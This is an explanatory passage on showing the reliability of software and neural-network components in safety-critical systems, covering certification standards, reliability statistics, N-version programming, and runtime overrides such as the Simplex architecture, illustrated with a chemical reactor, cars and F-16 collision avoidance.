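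If tests written from the requirements do not execute all the code, the developers have to find out why. They may have missed a test or a requirement, or the code may have no purpose. Level A also requires a check of any compiler-added machine code that developers cannot trace to the source. Many objectives at the higher levels also require independence, meaning that someone other than the author checks the work.

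These checks reveal little about a neural network. Its program mostly multiplies and adds, and often runs the same lines for every input, so a single test can achieve nearly full coverage. That coverage gives almost no evidence about whether the network will produce the wrong output for a hot batch, because the output depends on perhaps millions of learned numbers. The individual values of those numbers can't be traced to requirements either.

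IEC 61508 has a similar difficulty. Ladkin (2024) points out in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* that the standard's techniques do not handle software whose internal workings engineers cannot analyse. This is a strong reason to keep the reactor's network outside the trip.

### Cars and nuclear plants

Car makers use ISO 26262, which has four Automotive Safety Integrity Levels (ASILs), from A to the strictest, D. Engineers analyse hazards in the concept phase, before detailed design, as set out in the first edition (ISO, 2011). They score each hazard for severity (up to 3), exposure, meaning how often the car is in a situation where the fault would be dangerous (up to 4), and how hard it is for people to control (up to 3). A total of 10 gives ASIL D, and each point below that lowers the level by one. Hazards that total less than 7 need only ordinary quality management.

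A fault that locks the brakes at motorway speed could score the full 10. If the same fault were dangerous only on a rarely used type of road, with an exposure of 2, it would score 8, which corresponds to ASIL B. The score for control is often lower because a driver may be able to prevent the harm. That reduction doesn't apply when nobody is at the wheel, so handing the driving to AI can raise the ASIL required of the brakes even if their design stays the same.

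Higher ASILs call for stricter test coverage and more independent assessment. For example, ISO 26262 highly recommends MC/DC at ASIL D. It also sets a target at that level of fewer than 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures an hour, but only for random hardware failures. The 2018 edition is still current. ISO is preparing a third edition, and one of its parts went to a draft ballot in October 2026.

Nuclear power plants sort functions by importance to safety, and category A contains the most important, such as shutting down the reactor. IEC 61513 covers the plant's instrumentation and control as a whole, from safety goals to the requirements for each system. Its new edition, IEC (2026), has just replaced the 2011 edition. IEC 60880 covers the software for category A functions at every stage from requirements to operation (IEC, 2006). It requires a verification team whose managers are independent of the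 development team. A joint IEC/IEEE successor to IEC 60880 reached the final-draft stage in January 2026.

The nuclear categories do not correspond to bands of PFD, but plants still set numerical targets. At Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, the software in the main protection system needed a PFD no worse than 10⁻³. Littlewood and Strigini (2022) report in *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor* that the wider plant had other protections, including a hard-wired secondary system. As in the reactor example, a second layer makes the target for the first one easier to meet.

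### Can a software level stand in for a failure rate?

To estimate how often a failure condition will occur, engineers combine the failure rates of the parts that could cause it. Each pump and circuit board has a measured rate, but the software has none, so engineers have no measurement to support entering 10⁻⁹ for every level A program. Rapita Systems' table nevertheless lists 10⁻⁹ beside level A and 10⁻⁷ beside level B.

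DO-178C states that developing software to a level "does not imply the assignment of a failure rate for that software" (quoted in Daniels and Tudor, 2022, *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*). A level describes the development process. Two teams can meet all 71 objectives and still leave different faults in their software, and how often a fault causes a failure depends on where the software runs.

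The process can't make up for bad requirements either. Daniels and Tudor describe an Airbus A320 that overran the runway at Warsaw in 1993. Its software worked as specified, but the spoilers and thrust reversers deployed late because the requirements prevented them from deploying until both main landing gear legs carried weight.

One practical reason to read a level as a failure rate is that leaving the software out of the calculation treats it as perfect, which nobody believes. More rigorous development should also leave fewer faults, and the record in flight is very good. Daniels and Tudor report that in nearly 30 years, no aircraft has been lost in passenger service because software developed to DO-178B, the previous version, failed to implement its requirements. They oppose software failure rates, but take this record as evidence that the process is sufficient.

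Littlewood and Strigini reply that this is itself a statistical argument, and a loose one. Supporting it would require showing that most systems achieved 10⁻⁹ and that they did so because they followed DO-178. When Holloway and Graydon (2018) reconstructed the reasoning behind DO-178C for NASA and the FAA in *Explicate ’78*, they found it difficult to see why meeting the standard's objectives should justify concluding that the software is acceptable.

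Suppose engineers are 95% sure that a level A program achieves the target of 10⁻⁹ failures an hour, and think that otherwise it achieves 10⁻⁶. Their expected failure rate is then about 5 × 10⁻⁸ an hour, fifty times the target, and almost all of it comes from the 5% doubt. The level is therefore useful evidence about the failure rate, but using 10⁻⁹ as the rate ignores that doubt.

Daniels and Tudor also object to software failure rates in general. The usual model treats each run of a program like the toss of a weighted coin, with the same chance of failure every time. They give the example of a program that mishandles 29 February. If started on 1 March 2016, it would run for 35,040 hours without failing, then fail on 29 February 2020. Littlewood and Strigini reply that leaving leap days out of the tests is a textbook mistake and no reason to give up statistics. Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating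 Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, likewise argues that the examples violate the model's conditions.

The two sides disagree less than this exchange suggests. Both accept that statistics cannot confirm 10⁻⁹ before an aircraft enters service. Daniels and Tudor allow that the coin model might suit a simple interlock with no memory of earlier runs, and Littlewood and Strigini defend it for nuclear protection systems, where demands may be a year apart. The reactor's trip is a system of this kind, so it is reasonable to set a PFD for its software, but developing the software to a given SIL does not prove that it meets that PFD.

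The reactor calculation also assumes a software failure rate for the network, which is 0.5 demands on the trip a year. Failures at that rate are frequent enough for the plant to check the figure by counting trips. IEC 61511 requires the owner to record the assumed demand rate and its sources, so the owner has a figure to compare the count with. If the true rate were 0.5, the chance of three or more trips in the first year would be about one in 70. An owner who saw that many should suspect that the trip's reliability target is too lax. The count starts again whenever the network is retrained.

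## What testing can and cannot show

The reactor's owner can check the assumed demand rate by counting trips in service. Nobody can measure the trip system's reliability that way, because the vessel may burst if the system fails on a real demand. Most of the evidence has to come from tests before the system enters service, and simple formulas give the number of tests needed.

### How long a clean run has to be

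Suppose engineers feed the finished trip simulated pressure readings that climb towards the limit, as in a real upset, and it closes the valve every time. If its PFD were p, the chance of n successes in a row would be (1 − p)ⁿ. The engineers choose n so large that a trip with an unacceptable PFD would probably have failed at least once. If they accept a chance α that luck will fool them, they need

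n = ln(α) / ln(1 − p)

With the neural network installed, the trip needs a PFD of 4 × 10⁻⁴. Demonstrating this at 95% confidence (α = 0.05) requires n to be about 7,500 demands without a failure. The original target of 2 × 10⁻³ would have required only 1,500, so the network's mistakes have also made the test five times as long. Real demands come about once every two years, so 7,500 of them would take about 15,000 years. At ten minutes each, 7,500 simulated demands would take 52 days.

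For equipment that works continuously, the formula uses hours instead of demands. If failures arrive at a rate λ, the chance of none in a time t is e^(−λt), so the engineers need

t = −ln(α) / λ

The owner assumed that the network would cause 0.5 demands a year on the trip. Confirming this at 95% confidence takes six years of operation without a demand, or one year on six similar reactors. For an aircraft system with a limit of 10⁻⁹ failures an hour, confirming the limit at 99% confidence takes about 4.6 × 10⁹ hours without a failure, or 525,000 years. A thousand copies running in parallel would still take 525 years.

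### What makes a test count

Both formulas assume that the software stays the same. If the 6,000th demand reveals a fault and the engineers fix it, they have a new program, and strictly the count of failure-free demands returns to zero. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that there is no limit to how much worse a bad fix can make a program.

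The test demands also have to be independent. Replaying one recorded pressure rise 7,500 times counts as one test. The mix of test demands has to match the mix in service. If one real demand in 50 comes from a blocked cooling pipe and the tests include none, the trip could pass every test and still fail whenever the pipe blocks. Its PFD would then be 0.02, fifty times the target.

Testing also depends on recognising failures when they happen. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) observe that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests feasible. The main doubt then shifts to the test equipment and the oracle, which decides whether each answer was right. If the reactor's test equipment missed half of all failures, 7,500 clean results would support a PFD of only 8 × 10⁻⁴.

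### Why the strictest targets are out of reach

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, considers a system with a 10⁻⁹ probability of failing during a ten-hour flight. If one copy is tested, the expected time to the first failure is more than 1.1 million years. With 10,000 copies it is 114 years, and Butler and Finelli note that budgets rarely allow more than ten copies.

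Running the tests faster than real time helps if the system receives inputs rarely. Butler and Finelli calculated that a program that receives one input a month, and takes a tenth of a second to test on each, could in theory reach the same level in 16 days. A flight control computer handles ten or more inputs a second, so there is no idle time to skip. The reactor's trip, with a demand every two years, is much closer to the program with monthly inputs.

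Butler and Finelli found that extrapolating from bugs already fixed still left an impractical amount of testing. They used data from a program whose failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 as its programmers removed six bugs. They fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the failure probabilities and extended it until it reached the flight target, after 23 bugs had been removed. Even if the trend continued that far, finding the last of these bugs would take about 340,000 years of testing.

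Littlewood and Strigini explain why testing and fixing software improves its reliability more and more slowly. The faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first, so each later fault takes longer to find, and removing it helps less. In one command and control system they examined, making the average time between failures 3.6 times as long took almost 12 times as much testing.

Littlewood and Strigini also derived a rule for predicting future reliability from a period without failures. If an observer starts with no opinion about the failure rate and sees t₀ hours without a failure, the chance of at least t more failure-free hours is t₀ / (t₀ + t). A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has an even chance of running for another 1,000, and about a 1% chance of failing on the next ten-hour flight. Other ways of representing "no opinion" change these figures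 somewhat, but they argue that the differences cannot close a gap of several orders of magnitude.

### Do separate versions fail separately?

When no single program can be shown to reach 10⁻⁹, N-version programming might reach it by combining several less reliable ones. Separate teams write programs from the same specification, and the system uses the majority's answer. Butler and Finelli illustrate the appeal with three programs that each fail on one input in a million, a level that engineers can test. If the programs fail independently, two or more will fail together on only about three inputs in 10¹². At one input a second, the system would fail about once in 10⁸ hours. If the failures are not independent, the system's chance of failing in a single hour could be as high as 1%.

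In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each worked separately to write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. The researchers ran all the programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a carefully checked reference program.

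Six of the programs never failed, and only four failed on more than one input in a thousand. But two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, when about 126 would be expected if the programs failed independently. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. Four students had made the same mistake of comparing the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. This is valid in exact arithmetic but goes wrong in borderline cases when the computer rounds its numbers.

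Algirdas Avizienis, a pioneer of N-version programming, and several of his former students objected to the study. They said that the programmers were students on a course who followed no rigorous development process and tested too little, and that experiments at UCLA had produced different results.

In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs failed less often than the UCLA programs with published failure rates. They also found no evidence that the UCLA group had tested whether its programs failed independently. The group had counted identical faults, but different faults can also make two programs fail on the same input. A NASA study of 20 programs from four universities confirmed Knight and Leveson's result. The criticism about scale had some merit, since the programs were only a few hundred lines long, and Knight and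 Leveson had limited their conclusion to the problem they used.

Voting reduced the average failure rate from 0.0007 for single programs to 0.00004 for groups of three, a factor of about 17. Based on the programs' individual failure counts, the reduction would have been more than 600-fold if they had failed independently.

Having separate teams write two programs cannot entirely prevent the programs from failing together, because some inputs are harder than others for everyone. Suppose one demand in 100 is hard, and each program fails on a tenth of the hard demands and on no others. Each has a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 10⁻³. Multiplying the two PFDs gives 10⁻⁶ for both failing together, but if the programs fail independently on the hard demands, the true figure is 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 10⁻⁴.

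AI makes extra versions of a program easier to produce, but it has not made their failures independent. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI coding agents instead of students. Combining 23 models with three programming languages produced 69 programs, of which 48 passed the entry test. Two or more of these 48 failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if their failures were independent. Voting among groups of three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131.

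More than two-thirds of the possible groups of three never failed, which is encouraging. Some of those clean records will be luck, though, so anyone who picks a group because of its record needs to test it again on new inputs. Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification. Knight and Leveson, who used the same specification, had thought that ambiguity played no part in the shared faults they found.

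The same problem is likely with neural networks trained on similar data. If two pedestrian detectors were both trained on images with hardly any low sun, both will have trouble with glare, even if different companies built them. Engineers who want to claim that a second network improves reliability should therefore measure how often both fail on the same input instead of multiplying their separate error rates.

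Counting joint failures during testing may not show whether redundant software versions fail independently. Butler and Finelli give the example of versions that each fail once in 10,000 hours and fail together once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would probably show no joint failure. Engineers who then assumed independence would claim a joint failure rate of 3 × 10⁻⁸ an hour, more than 300 times too low.

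### Adding evidence from before the test

Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Littlewood and Strigini hold that the limit on credible reliability claims depends on the system and on what evidence engineers can collect about it. They reject the fixed limit, such as a PFD of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵, that other writers have often attributed to them.

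Bayesian statistics provides a way to combine test results with earlier evidence. The engineers state how confident they are before the test, and the results raise or lower that confidence. Suppose that code reviews and past projects leave them 90% sure that the trip's software has no fault that matters. In case it does have one, they assume a PFD of 4 × 10⁻⁴. After n clean demands, the chance that the software is faulty is

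0.1 × (1 − p)ⁿ / (0.9 + 0.1 × (1 − p)ⁿ)

This falls to 5% after about 1,900 demands, a quarter of the 7,500 the engineers would need if they relied on testing alone. The assumed PFD is cautious because a fault that caused failures more often would probably show up sooner, and a trip with a fault that caused them less often would meet the target anyway.

The saving depends entirely on the 90% figure, which itself needs evidence. Littlewood and Strigini consider a development method that has succeeded on all n projects so far. With no other information, the chance that it succeeds on the next is (n + 1) / (n + 2), so eight successes would justify 90%. But the ninth project has to be similar to the first eight, and someone has to know that those eight programs were free of important faults.

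At the strictest reliability targets, nearly all the support for a claim has to come from evidence that predates the test. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that, to claim an even chance of a million failure-free hours after only 1,000 hours of testing, an observer would essentially have to believe the claim before the test began.

### Pairing a tested channel with a simple one

A more useful approach for many plants is to combine two different channels, each able to make the process safe on its own. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, analyse a pair in which channel A is ordinary software that presumably contains faults. Channel B is "possibly perfect", meaning that it is so simple and has been analysed so thoroughly that it may contain no faults.

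The system fails only if both channels fail on the same demand, and B can fail only if it contains a fault. To be cautious, assume that a faulty B fails whenever A does. The result is a limit that Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modeling the probability of failure on demand…*, also use as their starting point:

system PFD ≤ PFD of A × probability that B is imperfect

Multiplying the probabilities is valid here, although it was wrong for two ordinary programs. Whether B contains a fault does not change from one demand to the next once its engineers have finished it, so B is no more likely to contain a fault on the demands that are hard for A. A measured PFD of 0.1 for B could not be multiplied in this way, because B might fail on exactly those demands.

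For the reactor, A could be the trip's existing software, and B could be a few lines of code on a separate processor that compare the pressure with a fixed limit. About 750 demands without a failure support a PFD of 4 × 10⁻³ for A at 95% confidence. If analysis leaves a 10% chance that B contains any fault, the upper bound on the pair's PFD is 4 × 10⁻³ × 0.1, or 4 × 10⁻⁴. Showing that a single channel meets this target would have taken 7,500 demands without a failure.

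The calculation covers only software faults, so stuck valves and a blocked pressure pipe need their own figures. The two numbers can also be wrong for the same reason, for instance if both sets of engineers relied on the same incorrect pressure limit.

A neural network could serve as A but is far too complex to serve as B. If A is a camera and a network that stop a robot arm when a person approaches, B might be a pressure mat on the floor that cuts the power when someone steps on it.

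### Why a benchmark score is not a failure rate

Developers usually report a network's accuracy on a benchmark, a fixed set of labelled examples. An accuracy of 99.9% does not imply a PFD of 10⁻³, because PFD is measured per demand rather than per example, and one demand may involve many similar examples.

*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) connects a safety requirement to the performance of a neural network in a system that warns pilots about No Entry signs as they taxi. The system is allowed to miss a sign in at most one in 5,000 taxi operations. Its camera supplies 12 images on each approach, and the system confirms a sign if the network finds it in at least six. If the network's errors in different images were independent, finding the sign in 90% of images would meet the requirement, because the system would miss only about one sign in 20,000.

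However, successive images of the same sign are not independent. Suppose low sun blinds the camera throughout one approach in 1,000. The score per image falls only from 90% to 89.9%, a drop few people would notice, but the system now misses at least one sign in 1,000, five times the limit. Yang and Wang's simulated pedestrian detector, described earlier, failed to detect a person for 12 consecutive frames because of glare. Pai assumes independence only to set the 90% requirement, and warns that engineers cannot rely on it when checking whether the finished system is good enough.

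A benchmark also has its own mix of conditions. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, tested a modern object detector on a large set of road images, counted how many of the pictured people it found, and sorted the results by weather and time of day.

| Conditions | People in the images | People found | Estimated detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All images together | 24,650 | 16,101 | 65% |
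| Clear, daytime | 4,242 | 2,758 | 65% |
| Rain, night | 375 | 218 | 58% |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 22 | 5 | 25% |

The overall figure is close to the one for clear days, so it does not show the problem in fog. The same network would find about 57% of people at a site where a fifth of them appeared in fog at dawn or dusk and the rest on clear days. A benchmark can also count a distant person on the pavement the same as a person in front of the bumper, so 35% is not the rate at which a car would fail to detect someone in its path.

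The method in *CUBICS* estimates the detection rate separately for each set of conditions and updates each estimate as new results arrive. It then weights the estimates by how often each set occurs. For people, this gave the same overall rate as pooling all the images, but about 21 times as much uncertainty, because some conditions had so little data. The results for the 22 people in fog are compatible with a true detection rate from about 8% to 45%. The images contained only one truck at night in fog, and the detector missed it. For that case, the method estimated a detection rate of 33% with very high uncertainty, rather than 0%.

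Such estimates depend on sorting the test results correctly. When Herd and colleagues deliberately filed some clear-day results under fog, the estimate for fog rose, and there was too little real fog data to correct it much.

Engineers can collect more data in shadow mode, in which the component receives live inputs but its outputs control nothing. On the reactor, the network could calculate feed rates for months while the old controller ran the valve. The engineers would learn how the network's feed rates differed from the old controller's, but not how the vessel would have responded to the network's rates. They need a simulation of the reactor for that.

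### Searching for rare failures

Most runs in an ordinary simulation are uneventful, so rare-event simulation generates more of the dangerous ones and then corrects the result for how rarely they occur.

In a method called importance sampling, engineers test the hard cases more often than they occur and give each failure correspondingly less weight. In an extreme version, they test only the hard cases. Suppose that 1% of demands on the reactor's trip involve the loss of both cooling and stirring, and that the trip's software can fail only on these. To keep its overall PFD within 4 × 10⁻⁴, the software then needs a PFD of no more than 0.04 on the hard demands. About 75 clean tests support that, instead of 7,500. But this works only if engineers know that the software cannot fail on the other 99%, perhaps through mathematical proof. If there is another kind of hard demand that nobody thought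 of, the 75 tests will not reveal it.

Another method, called splitting, suits the neural network. The engineers simulate the reactor under the network's control, keep the runs in which the pressure rose furthest, and start many new runs from the high-pressure states those runs reached, with small random changes. If one run in ten reaches the first of four pressure marks, and one in ten of the runs started at each mark reaches the next, the chance of reaching all four is 10⁻⁴. A few thousand runs can give a useful estimate, where ordinary simulation might need 100,000 or more.

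Splitting works because pressure rises gradually towards the limit, but software faults often cause failures without any such gradual change. The first Ariane 5 was lost when a number in its software exceeded 32,767; any value up to that limit would have been harmless. Littlewood and Strigini make a similar point about stress testing, in which engineers run a system under harsher conditions than it will meet in service. A bridge that carries twice its normal load will very probably carry the normal one, but software can survive a heavy load and then fail on an unusual combination of light ones. They therefore see stress testing as more useful for finding faults than for measuring reliability.

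For a camera-based network, fog and darkness act somewhat like stress, so testing in them is a good way to find weaknesses. To turn the results into a failure rate, engineers need to know how often such conditions occur and whether simulated fog affects the network as real fog does. They can check the simulation by comparing error rates in simulated and real fog, but with only 22 people in real fog, even a large difference could go unnoticed.

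## Limiting what an AI component can do

No realistic amount of testing can show that a neural network controlling a reactor's feed rate will never drive the pressure too high. Engineers can still limit the consequences through runtime assurance, in which a simpler controller takes over from the network before the pressure becomes dangerous. The case for safety then depends mainly on the simpler controller, which engineers can analyse.

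### The Simplex architecture

The classic design comes from Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois. In *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, Sha (2001) proposed using simple software to control complex software, and questioned the belief that diverse versions of a program make a system robust. His Simplex architecture was originally meant to let engineers try out new controllers on safety-critical equipment and update control software while it ran, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025).

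On the reactor, the neural network is the advanced controller, which performs well but has not been proven safe. The baseline controller is a few lines of verified code that cut the feed and open the cooling water valve fully. Several times a second, a monitor uses the latest measurements and the network's proposed feed rate to predict the state of the vessel one step later. If the baseline controller could still keep the vessel safe from that state, the monitor sends the network's command to the valve; otherwise, it sends the baseline's command.

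The switching rule depends on the recoverable region, the set of states from which the baseline controller can keep the process within its limits indefinitely. This region is smaller than the set of states that are currently within those limits. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit anything yet but can no longer brake in time.

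The system is safe because the process never leaves the recoverable region, whatever the network does. The process starts inside the region, and at each step either the monitor has checked that the network's command keeps it there or the baseline controller keeps it there.

Because the proof does not depend on any property of the network, engineers can retrain the network without verifying the monitor and the baseline again. This is a considerable advantage in a plant where software can be changed only during an outage. But Hobbs and colleagues warn that engineers still need some confidence in the advanced controller, even with runtime assurance. If the network were bad enough, the reactor's feed would be cut for most of the day.

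### When the override must act

Suppose the reactor's high-pressure trip acts at 20 bar, and the override has to keep the pressure from getting that far. The pressure can rise by at most 0.5 bar per second. After it crosses the override's threshold, it keeps rising for up to 3 seconds: perhaps half a second for the sensor and computer, one and a half for the valve to close, and one for the reaction to die down. The sensor may also read 0.3 bar too low. The override must therefore act by

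limit − (fastest rise × total delay) − sensor error = 20 − (0.5 × 3) − 0.3 = 18.2 bar

If the delay doubles to 6 seconds, for instance because the valve has become stiff, the threshold must drop to 16.7 bar. If nobody lowers it, the pressure can reach 21.5 bar. The plant should therefore regularly measure how long the valve takes to close, even if it always closes.

*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common switching rule that follows the same logic. Engineers shrink the recoverable region by a margin based on the highest rate of change and the length of a time step.

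A single threshold is easy to check, but it must be set low enough for the fastest possible pressure rise. When the vessel contains little unreacted liquid, the pressure might rise by no more than 0.1 bar per second, and the override could safely act as late as 19.4 bar. With the threshold at 18.2 bar, the override will sometimes interrupt the network when its actions are safe.

### Computing the recoverable region

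Reachability analysis is more precise. It calculates every state a process could reach from a given starting point, under a given controller and range of disturbances.

For the reactor, engineers might start with a pressure of 18.8 bar and 40 litres of unreacted liquid, and assume that the baseline controller has just taken over. The cooling water temperature and valve speed can vary slightly, so the calculation produces a band of possible pressures over time. The starting state is recoverable if the top of the band stays below 20 bar and every path ends in a state known to be safe, such as a cool vessel with the feed off and no liquid left to react. Repeating this for other combinations of pressure and liquid produces a map of the recoverable region.

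Engineers can draw this map in advance, so the monitor needs to do little more than look up the current state. Hobbs and colleagues report that this becomes impractical for systems with many variables, and that the resulting regions are often much smaller than they could be. One way to draw the map is to find a Lyapunov function, a quantity comparable to energy that always falls while the baseline controller is in charge. If the function starts below a certain value, it stays below it, so the states below that value form a region the process cannot leave. Engineers have used a version of this method for automated landing manoeuvres of an F-16 fighter, according to *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017).

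Alternatively, the monitor can simulate the baseline controller during operation. At every step, it calculates the state the network's command would lead to and simulates a recovery from there. It passes the command on only if that recovery succeeds. This method suits changing surroundings better, but small errors in the simulation model grow with the length of the simulated recovery. The simulation also checks the pressure only at intervals, so it could miss a brief peak between checks unless engineers add a margin.

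### Correcting a command instead of replacing it

A Simplex monitor gives the network full control until it has to take all of it away. With a control barrier function, the monitor can instead correct the network's command gradually. Engineers first describe the process by the equation

ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u

Here x is the state of the process, ẋ is its rate of change, and u is the command. The term f(x) is the change that would occur with a command of zero, and g(x) is the effect of each unit of command. The engineers then choose a function h(x) that is positive inside the safe region, zero on its edge and negative outside, so that it measures the remaining margin. A command is acceptable if

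L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)u + α(h(x)) ≥ 0

L_f h(x) is the rate at which the margin would change with a command of zero, and L_g h(x) is how much each unit of command adds to that rate. The first two terms add up to the margin's rate of change. Because the function α always increases and equals zero at zero, the condition lets the margin shrink quickly while it is large, slowly when it is small, and not at all when it is zero. h is a control barrier function if the equipment can always deliver some command that satisfies the condition. The monitor passes on the acceptable command closest to the one the network proposed.

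In a much simplified reactor, each litre per second of feed raises the pressure by 0.1 bar per second, and cooling lowers it by 0.3 bar per second. At the full feed of 8 litres per second, the pressure then rises by 0.5 bar per second, as before. Let P be the pressure in bar, h = 18.2 − P and α(h) = 0.1h. The condition becomes

0.3 − 0.1u + 0.1(18.2 − P) ≥ 0, or u ≤ 21.2 − P

Below 13.2 bar, the network can use the full feed. At 17.2 bar it gets at most 4 litres per second, and at 18.2 bar only 3, the most the cooling can balance.

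A real reactor is harder because fresh liquid reacts only after a delay, so the feed does not affect the pressure directly. This makes L_g h(x) zero, so the condition does not restrict the command. Hobbs and colleagues point to extended barrier functions for such cases. They think the main difficulty in using the method is finding a large enough safe region.

### Clamps, separate shutdown and advice

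An output clamp limits the network's command regardless of the vessel's state. For example, it might cap the feed at 5 litres per second. In the simplified reactor, the pressure would then rise by at most 0.2 bar per second, and the override would not need to act until the pressure reached 19.1 bar. But the cap reduces production even when the pressure is low. It also does not make the vessel safe by itself, because the pressure still climbs by 0.5 bar per second if the cooling fails.

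A rate clamp limits how quickly the command can change, for example by letting the feed rise by no more than half a litre per second each second. It should apply only to increases. If it also applied to reductions, cutting the feed from 5 litres per second to zero would take ten seconds, more than three times the delay that the 18.2 bar threshold depends on.

The override closes the same valve the network uses, so it doesn't work if that valve sticks open. The separate high-pressure trip doesn't rely on that valve and still works. However, the override acts earlier and can return control to the network within minutes, while a trip stops production until staff restart the plant.

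The reactor should have both. If the override prevents four out of five demands on the trip, the demand rate falls from 0.5 to 0.1 a year, and the trip's target goes back from SIL 3 to SIL 2. This factor of five is below the limit of 10 that the 2003 text of IEC 61511 sets for ordinary controllers. The calculation holds only if the override fails independently of the network and the trip.

In advisory use, the network recommends a feed rate and an operator decides whether to apply it, so a bad recommendation has no effect unless the operator follows it. But the operator cannot replace the override, since the pressure could climb 15 bar in the 30 seconds a person might need to notice and react. Advice is better suited to slow decisions, such as when to clean the cooling coils.

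### When stopping is not safe

The reactor is fail-safe because stopping it after a failure makes it safe. Its baseline controller only has to cut the feed and keep the cooling on until the remaining liquid has reacted. A system that must keep working after a failure needs a fail-operational design, with a baseline controller that can do the essential part of the job. Yang and Wang describe an intermediate option, fail-degraded operation, in which a self-driving car might slow down, increase its following distance and ask the driver to take over.

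An aircraft in flight has to be fail-operational. Hobbs and colleagues mention baselines that fly a fixed-wing aircraft in safe circles or put a spacecraft into a safe orbit. Circling is only temporary, because something still has to land the aircraft before the fuel runs out.

Such a baseline has to be reliable for hours. Suppose a network hands over control on one flight in 1,000 and the baseline then flies for two hours. If the baseline fails once in 100,000 hours, the aircraft loses control on about one flight in 50 million. The usual limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour allows one such loss in 100 million ten-hour flights, so the baseline would have to be twice as reliable. That is still far easier to demonstrate than 10⁻⁹ per hour for the network itself. However, the calculation assumes that the monitor detects every network error and that the cause of the error does not also affect the baseline.

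### What the records show

The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) has flown on F-16s since 2014. It continuously predicts the path of its own recovery manoeuvre and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. If the path comes too close to the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn, and the aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Hobbs and colleagues report that Auto GCAS recovered it less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

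Lockheed Martin, which helped develop Auto GCAS, says on its *Auto GCAS* page that the system has saved 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. In December 2026, the head of the company's Israeli division said it had saved at least that many when she announced that Israeli F-16s would get the system (NEWSru.co.il, *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей*, 2026).

In tests that ended in 2010, the F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system made 1,670 automatic pull-ups on 103 flights without a failure, according to the U.S. Air Force. If those pull-ups were independent and typical of real emergencies, the probability that a pull-up fails is at most about 0.0018, at 95% confidence. Crashes of undamaged, controllable aircraft into the ground cause 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. The system can prevent 98% of these crashes, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's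 *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*.

This is strong evidence that an override can work in service, but the advanced controller in these aircraft is a human pilot. Although the design does not depend on who or what is flying, a poorly trained network might fly at the ground much more often than a pilot, or in attitudes that nobody tested.

For learned components, much of the evidence still comes from simulators. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) added an override to a neural network that drives a simulated car. The override's monitor uses lidar (a laser distance sensor) and a conventional geometric method that provably detects any obstacle above a minimum height, which depends on the obstacle's distance. Below a certain speed, the car can therefore always stop in time for these obstacles.

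An earlier version, Perception Simplex, treats every obstacle it detects as being in the car's path. The new version also uses the network's estimate of where the lanes are, so it brakes for obstacles in the car's own lane but only releases the accelerator for those in the next lane. The researchers made the network miss a stationary obstacle and ran each design ten times for each obstacle position.

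| Design | Collisions, obstacle in the car's lane | Routes completed, obstacle in the next lane |
|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Synergistic Simplex | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

The gain in completed routes is large. In a separate simulator, where the monitor could also report the missed obstacle to the planning software, the car got past it in 29 of 39 runs instead of stopping.

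Ten runs without a collision are weak evidence of safety, since they are compatible with a collision rate of up to 26%. The safety claim depends on the proof, which assumes that the sensors work and that obstacles do not move towards the car. Bansal and colleagues prove that the monitor may use an output of the AI if that output neither feeds into obstacle detection nor depends on it. Lane detection meets this condition, but in their car one network detects both lanes and obstacles, using the same camera and lidar. Low sun could plausibly disrupt both kinds of detection at once, and they calculate that the new design can then be riskier than the old one.

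An owner judging the protection around industrial agents, such as those at the Fadhili gas plant, would need to know how many hours the agents have run, how often an override or trip has occurred, and how many of those were unnecessary.

### Where an override fails

An override can miss the same danger as the network if both rely on the same sensor. For example, if a crust blocks the pipe leading to a shared pressure sensor, both will receive a steady reading of 15 bar while the real pressure climbs. The override needs its own sensor, preferably of a different type, and software that checks whether the readings are recent and plausible.

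Engineers also have to decide what the override does when its own inputs fail. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life saving collision avoidance technology*, Auto GCAS depends on GPS and a terrain database. It stays inactive if a subsystem it relies on has failed, because with wrong navigation data it might roll the aircraft upside down and pull towards the ground. The reactor's override should instead cut the feed if its inputs fail, since stopping is safe there.

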